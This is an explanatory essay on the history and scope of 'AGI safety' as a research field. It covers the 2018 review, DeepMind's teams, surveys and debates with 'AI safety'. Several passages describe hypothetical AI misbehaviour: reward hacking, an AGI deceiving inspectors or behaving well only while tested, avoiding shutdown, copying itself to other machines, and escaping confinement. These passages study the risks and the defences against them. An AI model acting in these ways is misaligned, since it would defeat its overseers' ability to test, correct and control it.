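# "AGI safety" as a name for a research field

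## What does "AGI safety" mean, and what was it meant to set apart?

"AGI safety" is a name for research on preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that equals or exceeds human ability across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers adopted the name in the early 2010s, when no such system existed, to distinguish their subject from work on making existing AI systems reliable. They have never fully agreed on what the field covers. Some include misuse, in which people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, and others leave it out.

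The term AGI is older than the research field. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who used it for machines that rival the human brain "in complexity and speed". Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's paper, coined it again in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel. Most later definitions still require a broad range of abilities but drop the comparison with the brain.

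"Safety" also has more than one meaning. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) contrasts a broad reading, in which safety means preventing harm by any method, with one in which AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, the study of engineered systems and the settings in which people use them. The engineering reading leaves out, for instance, proposals to license AI models according to the computing power used to train them. Writing on AGI safety often includes public policy, so the broad reading fits it better.

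The name was meant to exclude near-term safety, the study of harms from systems already in use or soon to be, such as accidents with self-driving cars. Much of that work concerns robustness, a system's ability to keep working correctly when its inputs are unusual or chosen by an attacker. AGI safety researchers have more often been concerned with existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The name also covers severe harms short of that, such as those from an AGI that made new kinds of warfare possible.

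### Why generality and capability change the stakes

When a narrow system, built for one task or a few, fails, the failure is limited to those tasks, and its operators can usually repair it and carry on. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) rates such failures as moderately serious, like those in computer security. But a single failure of a superintelligent system could cause a catastrophe with no chance of recovery.

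The reasoning behind that claim leans on a particular definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would fit people, dogs, robots and programs alike. They settled on an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they describe every situation as an agent that acts in an environment and receives observations and numerical rewards in return, and they count as an environment anything that a computer could in principle simulate. The score of an agent π is then

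Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all environments μ. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ, with a cap that keeps it finite, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates μ. Simple environments therefore weigh more, and each extra bit of complexity halves the weight. A chess program, however strong, collects its rewards in the few environments that amount to chess and does poorly elsewhere, so its score stays low. Generality is part of the measure from the start.

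In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter conclude that when two agents with very different intelligence scores want incompatible things in a shared environment, the one with the higher score will typically get its way. They combine this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, so a system would not give up a foolish goal merely because it had become more capable. Many different goals also require the same intermediate steps, such as acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown.

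All this assumes that an AGI would be an agent with goals. Everitt and colleagues report that Eric Drexler disagrees, and thinks largely automated AI research could reach superhuman intelligence without any agent. Bostrom worries that even with such designs, people would have strong incentives to give their specialised tools more general powers.

One of their examples shows that a narrow system and a general one can fail in much the same way. An agent that was supposed to win a simulated boat race went in circles and crashed into obstacles because of a subtle design mistake in its reward function, the rule that awarded its points. The mistake had no serious consequences in a simulation, but they argue that an analogous one in an AGI could cause a severe catastrophe.

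### What one review counted as AGI safety

The 2018 review, written by researchers at the Australian National University, shows how the name was used in practice, because writing it meant deciding which work to include. It uses the definition of AGI given at the start of this section and contrasts AGI with the AI systems of the time, which solved "only narrow sets of tasks".

Everitt and colleagues give two reasons to study the safety of AGI, even though it does not exist and may never exist. The pragmatic reason is that an AGI nobody knows how to control could be catastrophic, and it is sensible to prepare even for unlikely disasters, as cities do when they put up earthquake-safe buildings where earthquakes are rare. This reason does not depend on a confident forecast, which matters because researchers' predictions vary widely. The surveys that Everitt and colleagues cite gave median dates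 for AGI between 2040 and 2061, and individual answers ranged from a few years away to never. The scientific reason is that how people could control machines more intelligent than themselves is an interesting question whether or not AGI ever arrives. That interest might justify the work of a few theorists, but the pragmatic reason is the main justification for the field.

From the research agendas of the time they drew seven clusters of problems:

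- Value specification is the problem of getting an AGI to work toward the right goals.
- Reliability is the problem of making it keep pursuing those goals, even if it can modify itself.
- Corrigibility means that the system cooperates when people try to fix a mistake in its design.
- Security covers protection against adversaries, including those who feed the system hostile inputs.
- Safe learning means avoiding fatal mistakes while the system is still in training.
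- Intelligibility means that people can understand the system's decisions.
- Societal consequences are the legal, economic, political and military effects of AGI, which only the agenda of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, was broad enough to cover.

Corrigibility is hard to motivate without something like AGI in mind, since the worry is about a system capable enough to foresee its own shutdown and prevent it. The same is true of a less studied problem on the list, that an AGI might run copies of itself on other machines, which would keep running after people switched off the original. Security, safe learning and intelligibility, by contrast, are also problems for anyone who sells an ordinary machine-learning product.

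Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that "there is not always a clear line" between ideas for safe AGI and other AI developments, and that many works contribute to both. Under security, they list adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that cause an image classifier to make a severe error. They include these because they consider deep learning, the technique behind such classifiers, a likely building block for future AGIs. They also list ReluPlex, a method for formally verifying how a neural network behaves. Its inventors had used it on networks of 300 nodes in eight layers, which are far smaller than a general system would be.

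The review treats safe exploration, the problem of learning by trial and error without making disastrous mistakes, the same way. DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games, makes on the order of a million catastrophic mistakes during training, such as jumping off a cliff. William Saunders and colleagues had a person label examples of dangerous actions, trained a second network to recognise them, and let that network overrule the first. This prevented every catastrophe in simple settings and a significant fraction in more complex ones. The reviewers connect the problem to AGI only by remarking that they would not want an AGI to "set off all nuclear weapons in a burst of curiosity" late in its training.

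The oddest inclusion is a 2017 agenda by Ion Stoica and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley. The reviewers say its connection to AGI "has all but vanished", but they still draw on it for three of their seven clusters (security, safe learning and intelligibility).

So they sorted research more by purpose than by technique, and the purpose could be theirs rather than the original researchers'. A study of adversarial examples belongs to near-term safety when the aim is to protect a car's camera, and to AGI safety when someone reads it for what it implies about later systems, even though the methods are the same. This is a legitimate way to define a field (cancer research includes cell biology, statistics and surgery), but it blurs the boundary between near-term and AGI safety. Everitt and colleagues even count the near-term benefits of many solutions as another argument for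 AGI safety research.

### Can anyone test a system with no fixed purpose?

A field defined by its purpose needs a reasonably clear idea of what it is preparing for, and some critics deny that "AGI" provides one. Timnit Gebru and Émile P. Torres made this case in a 2024 paper, which Jaiswal (2025) summarised for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They argue that engineers cannot test a system for safety without an account of what people should and should not use it for. The builders of AGI want a system for any task, so they can give no such account, and nobody can "design appropriate tests". Much of the paper ties the pursuit of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, but the argument about testing does not depend on that history. Gebru and Torres also call existing products of the race to AGI "unscoped and thus unsafe", and they urge researchers to build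 "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

This conflates two complaints. One is that the term "AGI" has no agreed meaning, and the other is that a system meant for every purpose cannot be tested, however AGI is defined. Graded definitions of AGI answer the first complaint fairly well but do much less to answer the second.

AGI has no agreed definition. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes deep controversy in the field over what AGI is and what its goals and risks are. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in a 2024 interview that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the year AGI had arrived, according to Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) compared nine definitions.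 OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", while Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig held that the language models of mid-2023 were already AGIs. Depending on the definition, AGI safety might concern products already on sale or machines decades away.

Morris and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale in place of a single threshold. It measures performance, meaning how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality, meaning the range of tasks on which it does that well. Only non-physical tasks count, and a system gets a general rating if it reaches the standard on most of them. Morris and colleagues placed the examples on the scale approximately, rating the language models as of September 2023.

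| Level | Standard of performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none | calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (people do the tasks) |
| 1, Emerging | equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2, Competent | at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | none yet |
| 3, Expert | at least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | none yet |
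| 4, Exceptional | at least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | none yet |
| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, Stockfish | none yet |

On this scale, the contrast between narrow and general failures becomes a gradient. Below the Expert level, Morris and colleagues expect risks to come mostly from how people use the systems. At Expert AGI, they expect job losses to grow while errors in carrying out tasks become less of a problem. They place existential risk mainly at the top two levels, where a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them to achieve a badly specified goal.

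Google DeepMind uses a level of capability to set the scope of its research programme. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) plan for Exceptional AGI and leave the novel risks of superintelligence to later work. They also set aside mistakes, arguing that ordinary safety engineering can deal with them. One example is an AI agent that overloads a power line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. This boundary is firmer than the one in the 2018 review, but it is based on the level of capability and the severity of the harm, and Shah and colleagues note that their categories of risk apply to AI in general.

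Morris and colleagues offer no benchmark for their scale. They hold that nobody could list every task open to a general intelligence, they hesitate to fix the share of tasks a system must pass, and they suggest a "living benchmark" to which testers keep adding. The Legg–Hutter measure is exact, but *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) acknowledges that the definition is purely theoretical and unsuited to evaluating real agents directly. In 2026, Burnell and colleagues, including Morris and Legg, still found no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI. They propose comparing systems with a representative sample of adults on ten cognitive faculties, and they report large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking) and social cognition. Even a complete profile of this kind would measure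 only ability. Measuring a system's readiness to take risks, or its behavior in a particular workplace, requires separate tests.

A more practical reply is to test for specific dangers instead of every use. Shah and colleagues describe how to do this for misuse. Researchers work out how an attacker could do severe harm with a model, assemble tasks that stand in for the abilities the attacker would need, and set a score below which they can argue that the model could not enable that harm. If the model scores higher, the developer adds safeguards, which a red team (a group playing the attacker) then tries to break. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), 51 specialists gave evaluations for dangerous capabilities a mean rating of 1.88, where 2 was the strongest agreement.

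But such tests cover only the dangers someone has thought of, and Shah and colleagues admit that a real attacker may put in much more effort than the testers. Critics of the AGI project are not the only people who doubt testing. In *Science*, Cohen, Kolt and Bengio urge governments to prepare for AI systems that nobody can safely test.

General-purpose models are now widely used, so AI can no longer be described as a collection of narrow tools, as it reasonably could in 2018. The objection from scope has become a stronger criticism of AI because it now applies to products people use every day, but a weaker criticism of the name "AGI safety" because these models would raise the same difficulty under any other name. A company can still limit what a general model does in a given product and test that product. This is close to what Gebru and Torres ask for, though it suits a hospital's scheduling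 tool better than a chatbot that takes any request. The ratings in the table are three years old, and there is no agreed test for where later models fall on the scale. Since generality alone no longer separates AGI from products on the market, the boundary depends on capability and the severity of possible harm, both of which are matters of degree.

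## Who has used the label, and for what work?

The name is older than the 2018 review. The work it describes grew partly out of criticism of machine ethics, the study of how machines with some autonomy should behave. In *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (2012), Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville and Joshua Fox, an associate of the Singularity Institute, wrote that most papers in machine ethics did little more than argue over which human school of ethics to build into machines. These papers also discussed machines no more intelligent than people, while Yampolskiy and Fox were worried about far more intelligent ones. Laws and bargains restrain people because people fear punishment and need each other's cooperation, but a much more powerful AI could evade monitoring and would need nothing that humans could offer. Yampolskiy and Fox therefore wanted engineers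 to design goals that serve human values and to prove, if possible, that a system would keep those goals while it improved itself.

One paper with AGI in its title called it a "new term of art" and used it interchangeably with "AI", but still named the field "AI Safety Engineering".

Some of the problems Yampolskiy and Fox discussed make little sense for an ordinary product. One is how to use an isolated superintelligent system without giving it a chance to escape. For example, a scientist who has thought of two possible cures for cancer, each of which would take three years to develop and test, could ask the system which to try first. A bad answer would waste three years. The answer cannot be a trick, because a human devised both cures, and it takes only about one bit per option, which leaves little room for a hidden message. They considered such confinement a stopgap that a superintelligence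 might still defeat.

Kaj Sotala and Yampolskiy circulated a survey of proposed responses to AGI risk in 2013 and published it in a journal the following year. The 2018 review treats it as an earlier survey of the AGI safety literature. The Singularity Institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was using "AGI safety" freely by August 2014. MIRI argued in *Groundwork for AGI safety engineering* that the subject was more than an extension of safety work on narrow AI.

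The argument starts from verification, or checking that a program meets its specification. Existing AI software was already hard to verify, and autonomous programs, such as one that steers a Mars rover, were harder. MIRI accepted that AGI is in many ways an extreme case of these familiar difficulties. But a general system that models its surroundings would also model its programmers, and it might act to look safer to inspectors than it is. Engineers who consider only ordinary software faults could miss this.

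MIRI divided the early research in two. Verification-directed work extends existing tools, for example by making AI systems easier to inspect. In requirements-directed work, researchers ask what people should want from an AGI and build toy mathematical models to find the difficulties. One difficulty is how an agent that rewrites its own code could be confident in the new version. The models of the time ran into paradoxes of self-reference on this question. MIRI mostly did requirements work, in part because so few other people did.

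The requirements for a chess program are easy to state, but MIRI argued that it is hard to write a specification or a valid test for a general system, because its users will want to use it in more and more settings. MIRI concluded that theorists should start early. Gebru and Torres raised a similar objection ten years later, but concluded that engineers should build something narrower.

### DeepMind's team and its names

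Google DeepMind has used the name longest for a team, though perhaps not for as long as its own account suggests. Rohin Shah, who leads the team, wrote in early 2025, in *AGI Safety and Alignment Google DeepMind is hiring*, that DeepMind has had an AGI safety team since 2016. But in the early years, two of its researchers called it "AI safety" instead. Victoria Krakovna said when she joined that she was in "DeepMind's AI safety group", as Business Insider reported. In March 2018, Jan Leike told the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that he belonged to the "technical AI safety team", though he described his work there as technical questions about making AGI safe.

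By June 2019 the name had changed. In the interview *Pushmeet Kohli on DeepMind's plan to make AI systems robust & reliable* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), both Robert Wiblin and Kohli spoke of the "technical AGI safety team". Kohli led a different group, which worked on the safety of machine learning as it then existed. His researchers searched for the inputs on which a neural network fails worst. They also tried to prove limits on a network's answers for a whole region of inputs at once.

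Kohli called the two groups "sister teams" that shared techniques. His own team looked at problems "which are happening today", while the AGI team looked at very hard problems he expected to arise within a few years. Besides timing, the one clear difference he named was in how builders can describe what they want from a system. A limited language is enough for a system that works in a single domain, but an AGI could in principle solve any problem, and it is unclear what language would be enough for that. He thought the problems were otherwise much the same at an abstract level.

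Leike described the AGI group more fully that December in the Future of Life Institute's *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike* (2019). The group had roughly three subteams. One modelled the incentives agents could have in different situations, one studied how existing agents made decisions, and Leike's own tried to train agents to act on their users' intentions. Elsewhere in the company, people worked on robustness to hostile inputs, fairness, the verification of neural networks, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model.

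*DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (2022) shows that two teams under the umbrella name "DeepMind Technical AGI Safety" applied it differently. The Alignment team required an explanation of how each new project would reduce existential risk. The Scalable Alignment team worked mainly with large language models, partly because they could cause both near-term and long-term harm, and it welcomed applicants who were mainly concerned about near-term harm. If the label had been reserved for work intended to reduce existential risk, it would have covered the Alignment team's projects but only some of the Scalable Alignment team's.

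Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024), in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, described a reorganised group. It now had two parts:

- AGI Alignment included subteams on interpretability and on how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves.
- Frontier Safety tested models for dangerous capabilities and worked on the Frontier Safety Framework, Google's policy for deciding when a model needs extra safeguards.

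The group was part of a larger organisation that also included Gemini Safety, which did the safety training for the company's current models. The group had grown by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024.

In the discussion under *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked how many people did this work. A co-author replied that any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on where one drew the boundaries. That range excluded people working on "present day safety or adversarial robustness".

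Another reader asked why the group did so little work on breaking current models and then training them to resist, while conceding that this was "more 'AI' than 'AGI' safety". A member of the group answered that other teams, such as Gemini Safety, did a great deal of it. The member guessed that if the AGI group did only this work, its research would progress about ten times more slowly, because most practical safety work has little bearing on problems such as misalignment. The distinction therefore mattered a good deal to how the company divided its labour, although the same reply acknowledged that there was no sharp line between the AGI group's work and Gemini Safety's.

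In his hiring post, Shah compared Google's spending on technical AGI safety with that of a large charitable funder. For Google, he counted only the team of people "motivated by AGI safety in particular". He excluded other teams, including those that worked on robustness, although he called their research clearly relevant. Like the 2018 review, Shah sorted by purpose, but he sorted people and budgets rather than research, and he went by the researchers' own motives.

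The group's description of itself has also shifted a little. It gave its subject as "existential risk from AI systems" in 2024 and as the broader "severe harms" in early 2025. Shah and Farquhar (2026) returned to existential risk in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* and called the group the main one at the company working directly on technical approaches to it.

The group's work has changed more than the description of it. In 2024 the group did much of the Frontier Safety work itself, but by 2026 many teams across Google shared it. Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 that his team now needed people who would get obvious safety measures into products more than people who would look for the ideal ones. He still treated "present-day safety" as separate, giving as examples tests of whether a model will help write a suicide note or incite violence. The group has also begun to work on aligning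 current Gemini models, work it used to avoid.

### What DeepMind's 2025 paper includes

Shah and Farquhar still refer readers to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* for the group's overall thinking. In that paper, Shah and colleagues plan only as far as Exceptional AGI and consider only severe harm, meaning incidents serious enough to "significantly harm humanity". They sort the ways this could happen into four areas and concentrate on two of them.

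| Area of risk | What happens | Treatment in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | A user tells the system to do harm, against the developer's intent | Main subject |
| Misalignment | The system knowingly does harm, against the developer's intent | Main subject |
| Mistakes | The system does harm without knowing that it will | Left to ordinary safety engineering |
| Structural risks | People, organisations or AI systems interact harmfully, and no single one is at fault | Left mainly to new norms and institutions |

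The sorting depends largely on who, if anyone, has bad intent, because that determines the remedy. If the adversary is a user, the developer can protect the model from theft, restrict dangerous abilities to vetted customers and monitor for suspicious requests. If the adversary is the AI system, the developer first tries to train it better, using other AI systems to help people judge its work. In case that fails, the developer also treats the model as an untrusted insider and limits what it can access.

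"Knowingly" has a very wide meaning here. It covers a model that has picked up a bias by something like instinct, and one whose training has taught it that a harmful action is good. The areas can overlap, for instance if a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help copy it out of the company's computers.

Structural risks are the largest omission from the DeepMind paper. Shah and colleagues leave them out because each tends to need its own solution and a single developer can do little about them. The 2018 review put the legal, political and military consequences of AGI in a separate cluster, so the DeepMind paper is narrower here, as the word "technical" in its title suggests. A reader who took the paper as a definition of the whole field would conclude that AGI safety hardly covers an arms race between countries, although many people who use the name worry about one.

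The paper's assumptions also explain why research on a future AGI now looks so much like research on current products. MIRI wrote in 2014 that it knew very little about how an AGI would work, and this was a good reason to turn to mathematics. Shah and colleagues assume that AGI will come from foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind today's chatbots. They think it could plausibly arrive by 2030, so they prefer safeguards that developers can quickly add to existing training methods. They also expect no large sudden jump in ability without a comparable increase in computing power and research effort, which would let researchers test their methods on each generation of models and correct them before the next. If such a jump did happen, the early tests could be falsely reassuring, and some of MIRI's original worry about unfamiliar kinds of failure would apply again.

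### Does AGI safety include misuse?

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AGI, would exclude misuse, which is half of the paper's main subject. By his definition, if an evil person uses an AGI to kill everyone, this "still counts as successful 'AGI safety'". He admits that this sounds odd, but argues that people already talk this way about nuclear weapons safety, which does not cover a deliberate, authorised launch, though nobody would call such a launch safe. Byrnes considers misuse a real problem and excludes it only as a matter of terminology.

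By Byrnes's definition, much of the work done by one half of DeepMind's AGI safety group was not AGI safety, because that half, the Frontier Safety team, had worked mainly on misuse up to 2024. His definition has the advantage of separating the scientific question of how to build a system that does what its designers intended from measures such as vetting customers, which do not help answer it.

But the nuclear comparison supports him less than it appears to. The people who order an authorised launch are entitled to control the weapon. Misuse, as Shah and colleagues define it, is use against the developer's wishes, which is more like a thief setting off a stolen warhead. An authorised launch is closer to a developer deliberately using its own AGI for harm, which DeepMind's definition of misuse also excludes. This is not misalignment either, since the system would be doing what its developer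 intended. Someone who relied on either definition alone could overlook this danger.

A company has a practical reason to keep misuse and misalignment together. The paper's defences against both include monitoring and limits on access, and building these twice would be wasteful. The title's "safety and security" may be the better compromise, since it covers protection against hostile people without stretching the word "safety".

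### A report, a course and a survey

Outside DeepMind, Richard Ngo did much to spread the name. He had been a research engineer on the company's AGI safety team, according to 80,000 Hours. In October 2019 he published *Technical AGI safety research outside AI*, a list of 30 questions that would probably require expertise from other fields to answer. He used "technical AGI safety" to include questions that could depend on economists, such as how strong the economic or technological pressures are to build very general systems instead of narrow ones.

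Ngo followed this in 2020 with a report called *AGI safety from first principles*, and he designed a course called AGI Safety Fundamentals. In 2022, when he was working on governance and forecasting at OpenAI, he discussed the report on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk. The episode, *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, was about how to align superhuman AI systems with human intentions, which is close to Byrnes's sense of the name. The course later became AI Safety Fundamentals, so newcomers no longer met the field under the name AGI safety.

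The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, used the name more broadly in its 2023 survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*. The survey defined AGI safety and governance practices as the internal policies, processes and structures that AGI labs use to reduce risk. This definition does not specify which risks, so it includes misuse. It also includes measures that have little to do with how a model works, such as a company's general risk management.

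GovAI invited 92 specialists from AI companies, universities and civil society to rate 50 statements about what AGI labs should do, and 51 replied. The scale ran from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every statement had a positive average, and the mean across all of them was 1.39. Of the respondents, 98% agreed that labs should assess risks before releasing a model, bring in outside auditors and restrict unsafe uses. Requiring a lab to notify other labs had the lowest average, at 0.4.

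Respondents from AGI labs were more favourable than those from universities, with means of 1.54 and 1.16, even though the labs would bear the cost. Some of the statements described things that individual labs already did or planned to do, which may partly explain the difference. GovAI chose participants for their knowledge of the area, so the result shows agreement among people already involved in AGI safety and governance, and is much weaker evidence of what AI researchers as a whole think.

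In its survey, GovAI counted Microsoft and Meta as "AGI labs" because they did similar research, even though they did not fit its definition of a lab with the stated goal of building AGI. GovAI also acknowledged that most of the practices in the survey were not specific to AGI labs and might suit any developer of increasingly general systems.

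## Why not simply say "AI safety"?

"AI safety" is the better-known name, and many people use it for the same work, but it can also mean preventing harm from any AI system, including those in ordinary products. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, David Krueger (2026) describes how the name widened. Krueger has long worked on existential risk and was a founding research director at the British government's AI institute. He writes that the field adopted "AI safety" around 2015, in what he sees as an effort to make concern about existential risk respectable by grouping it with problems such as "making self-driving cars not crash". He cites *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley.

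Krueger thinks the effort partly succeeded, but it diluted the name. Yarin Gal, his fellow research director at the British institute, was happy to call his own work AI safety but did not accept the label "AI existential safety".

### What "Concrete Problems" covered

The 2016 paper bears out part of this account. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, wrote about accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from poor design. They noted that in public discussions people often called the reduction of accident risk "AI safety". They thought that talk of superintelligent agents could become needlessly speculative, and they preferred problems that researchers could test on the systems of the time. They illustrated five such problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

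- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that lets it clean faster.
- Reward hacking: a robot that earns reward when it sees no mess switches off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep lost phones, though people can check its choices only occasionally.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with ways of mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet.
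- Distributional shift: cleaning methods that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mentions autonomous vehicles only in its introduction, in a list of areas where AI had advanced, so the car crash example is Krueger's own shorthand. The paper also widened "AI safety" less than he implies, because it covered present-day systems but only their accidents. It listed privacy, fairness, security and the abuse of AI by criminals as related problems outside its subject. Bias came under the name later, and Krueger recalls that it became a major target of early safety work on language models.

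"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" promises that its research would help with "both short- and long-term" risks, which fits Krueger's account, but we can't tell from the text whether its authors wanted respectability. They may simply have believed that small accidents and large ones have the same causes. The paper's discussion of reward hacking moves from the robot that closes its eyes to an agent whose reward comes from a person, and which could therefore gain by coercing or harming that person. Krueger gave feedback on the paper, so he is a well-placed witness, but the motive is his interpretation.

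The narrow meaning of "AI safety" remained in use. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) defines AI safety as the study of long-term risks from AGI, yet cites "Concrete Problems" as the field's landmark paper. "AGI safety" has been used for a narrower set of problems in at least one case. "Concrete Problems" includes an agent that overloads a power grid because it is wrongly confident that a region needs more electricity. DeepMind's 2025 paper on AGI safety gives a very similar failure as an example of what it leaves to ordinary engineering.

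### Short-term and long-term safety

Because "AI safety" no longer separated the two kinds of concern, people added adjectives. Krueger recalls that "short-term safety" covered both car crashes and AI ethics (the study of fairness, accountability and transparency), although these were almost entirely separate fields. "Long-term safety" meant existential risk and implied that it was far off, which he never believed.

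The adjectives also came to stand for two camps. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, called them "presentists" and "futurists" and proposed to reconcile them through their shared interest in AI. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that the two sets of issues are connected. They wrote that people worried about the distant future should care about present policies and collaborations, which could affect later outcomes, and that people working on present problems could use the other camp's forecasts and contingency planning.

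A year later came an objection to the terms themselves. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers used them for four different things:

- Capabilities: whether the research concerns current AI systems or much more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether it concerns immediate effects on society or effects much further in the future.
- Certainty: whether the problem is well understood or speculative.
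- Extremity: whether the research covers harms of every size or gives priority to very large ones.

How capable an AI system is, how soon it is built, and how long its effects last often do not go together. Today's algorithms might entrench an inequality that lasts for generations. Prunkl and Whittlestone feared that researchers were neglecting such long-term effects of near-term systems because they belonged to neither the near-term nor the long-term camp. An AGI built by 2030, which DeepMind considers plausible, would be both advanced and near-term.

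The confusion also obscured what people disagreed about. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist, tried to rebut Bostrom's warnings about superintelligence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never assumed it was imminent. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the risk now.

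They would prefer researchers to say where their work falls on each of the four dimensions. That would be more accurate, but a team can hardly use it as a name. "AGI safety" specifies how capable the AI is and suggests how extreme the danger is. Unlike "long-term safety", it doesn't imply when the danger will arrive.

### The argument against a separate discipline

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that catastrophic risk should not have its own discipline. They defend the Safety Conception, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from developing and deploying AI systems. They think many researchers would agree if asked. In practice, though, many researchers follow the Catastrophic Conception, under which the field deals only or mainly with catastrophic harm from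 future systems, and treat work on bias, misinformation and privacy as marginal.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite as one example the opening of Ngo's 2020 report, where he says that the key concern behind "technical AGI safety research" is that people might build agents much more intelligent than themselves. They read "AGI safety" as his name for the field that others call AI safety, not for a second discipline, and take it as a sign that he accepted the Catastrophic Conception. They add that their argument applies to any separate discipline for existential risk from advanced AI, whatever its label.

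They then use two tests to ask which concept of AI safety would be best to have. One is whether the concept explains what the field's typical research programmes have in common. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models, and methods such as interpretability have no special connection with catastrophe. The Catastrophic Conception would arbitrarily exclude much of this work. It would also obscure common causes. For example, a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text it learned from.

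The other test is whether the concept helps to reduce harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare a research community that ranks every project by the harm it can be expected to prevent with one that considers only future catastrophes. The second community would automatically give low priority to work on present harms, and governments would not consult the people who understand those harms. It would also draw an odd distinction between teams running similar experiments on a current model, because only a team that claimed its results would carry over to future systems could call its work AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say the people who make that claim are those who already accept the Catastrophic Conception.

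An obvious worry is that work on catastrophic risk would lose priority in the broader community. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, though they suspect it would not. They conclude that AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and that both kinds of research should appear at the same conferences.

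This is a good argument against treating AI safety as only the study of catastrophes, but a weaker one against giving a subfield its own name. Cardiology has its own journals and conferences, and nobody concludes that the rest of medicine is marginal. Their reading of Ngo also doesn't fit DeepMind, where the AGI safety team worked alongside another team that studied the safety of existing machine learning.

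The practical test also favours the broad concept almost by stipulation, because if a community ranked every project by the harm it would prevent, any restriction could only make its choices worse. But real funders and reviewers tend to favour results they can check, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves say that work on existing systems is much easier to do and to assess. A broad field could therefore drift toward present harms even if graver ones deserved more attention.

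### The case for keeping them apart

The best reason for separate names is that different threats can require different work. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) makes this argument about accidents and deliberate attacks. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message and random noise corrupts it. Bob can detect the change with a checksum, a short value that Alice calculates from the message and sends along with it. But an attacker who alters the message can also calculate a new checksum, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

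AGI may differ from ordinary products in a similar way. An ordinary test works because a faulty product does not try to pass it. A system that could recognise the test could defeat it by behaving well until it was over, much as the attacker defeats the checksum. Lin and colleagues would still call this a safety problem, because no malicious person is involved. Yet DeepMind's defences against it, which treat the model as an untrusted insider, come largely from security. So the distinction between safety and security does not capture what is different about AGI.

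Different aims can also conflict. Lin and colleagues point out that making a model more transparent helps engineers find faults but may show attackers its weaknesses, and that training a model to withstand attacks may make it less accurate or less fair to ordinary users. They worry that using one name for everything makes it harder for people to match the remedy to the risk and for funders to decide what they are paying for.

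A broad name can hide neglect in the same way. A company could spend its entire safety budget on stopping a chatbot from insulting customers and truthfully report that it spends a lot on AI safety. Harding and Kirk-Giannini fear the opposite abuse, in which a company talks about future catastrophes while resisting effective regulation. A narrower name would prevent the first abuse but not the second. These risks show that a budget should specify which harms it is meant to prevent, but not that the researchers need separate disciplines.

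### DeepMind turns to current models

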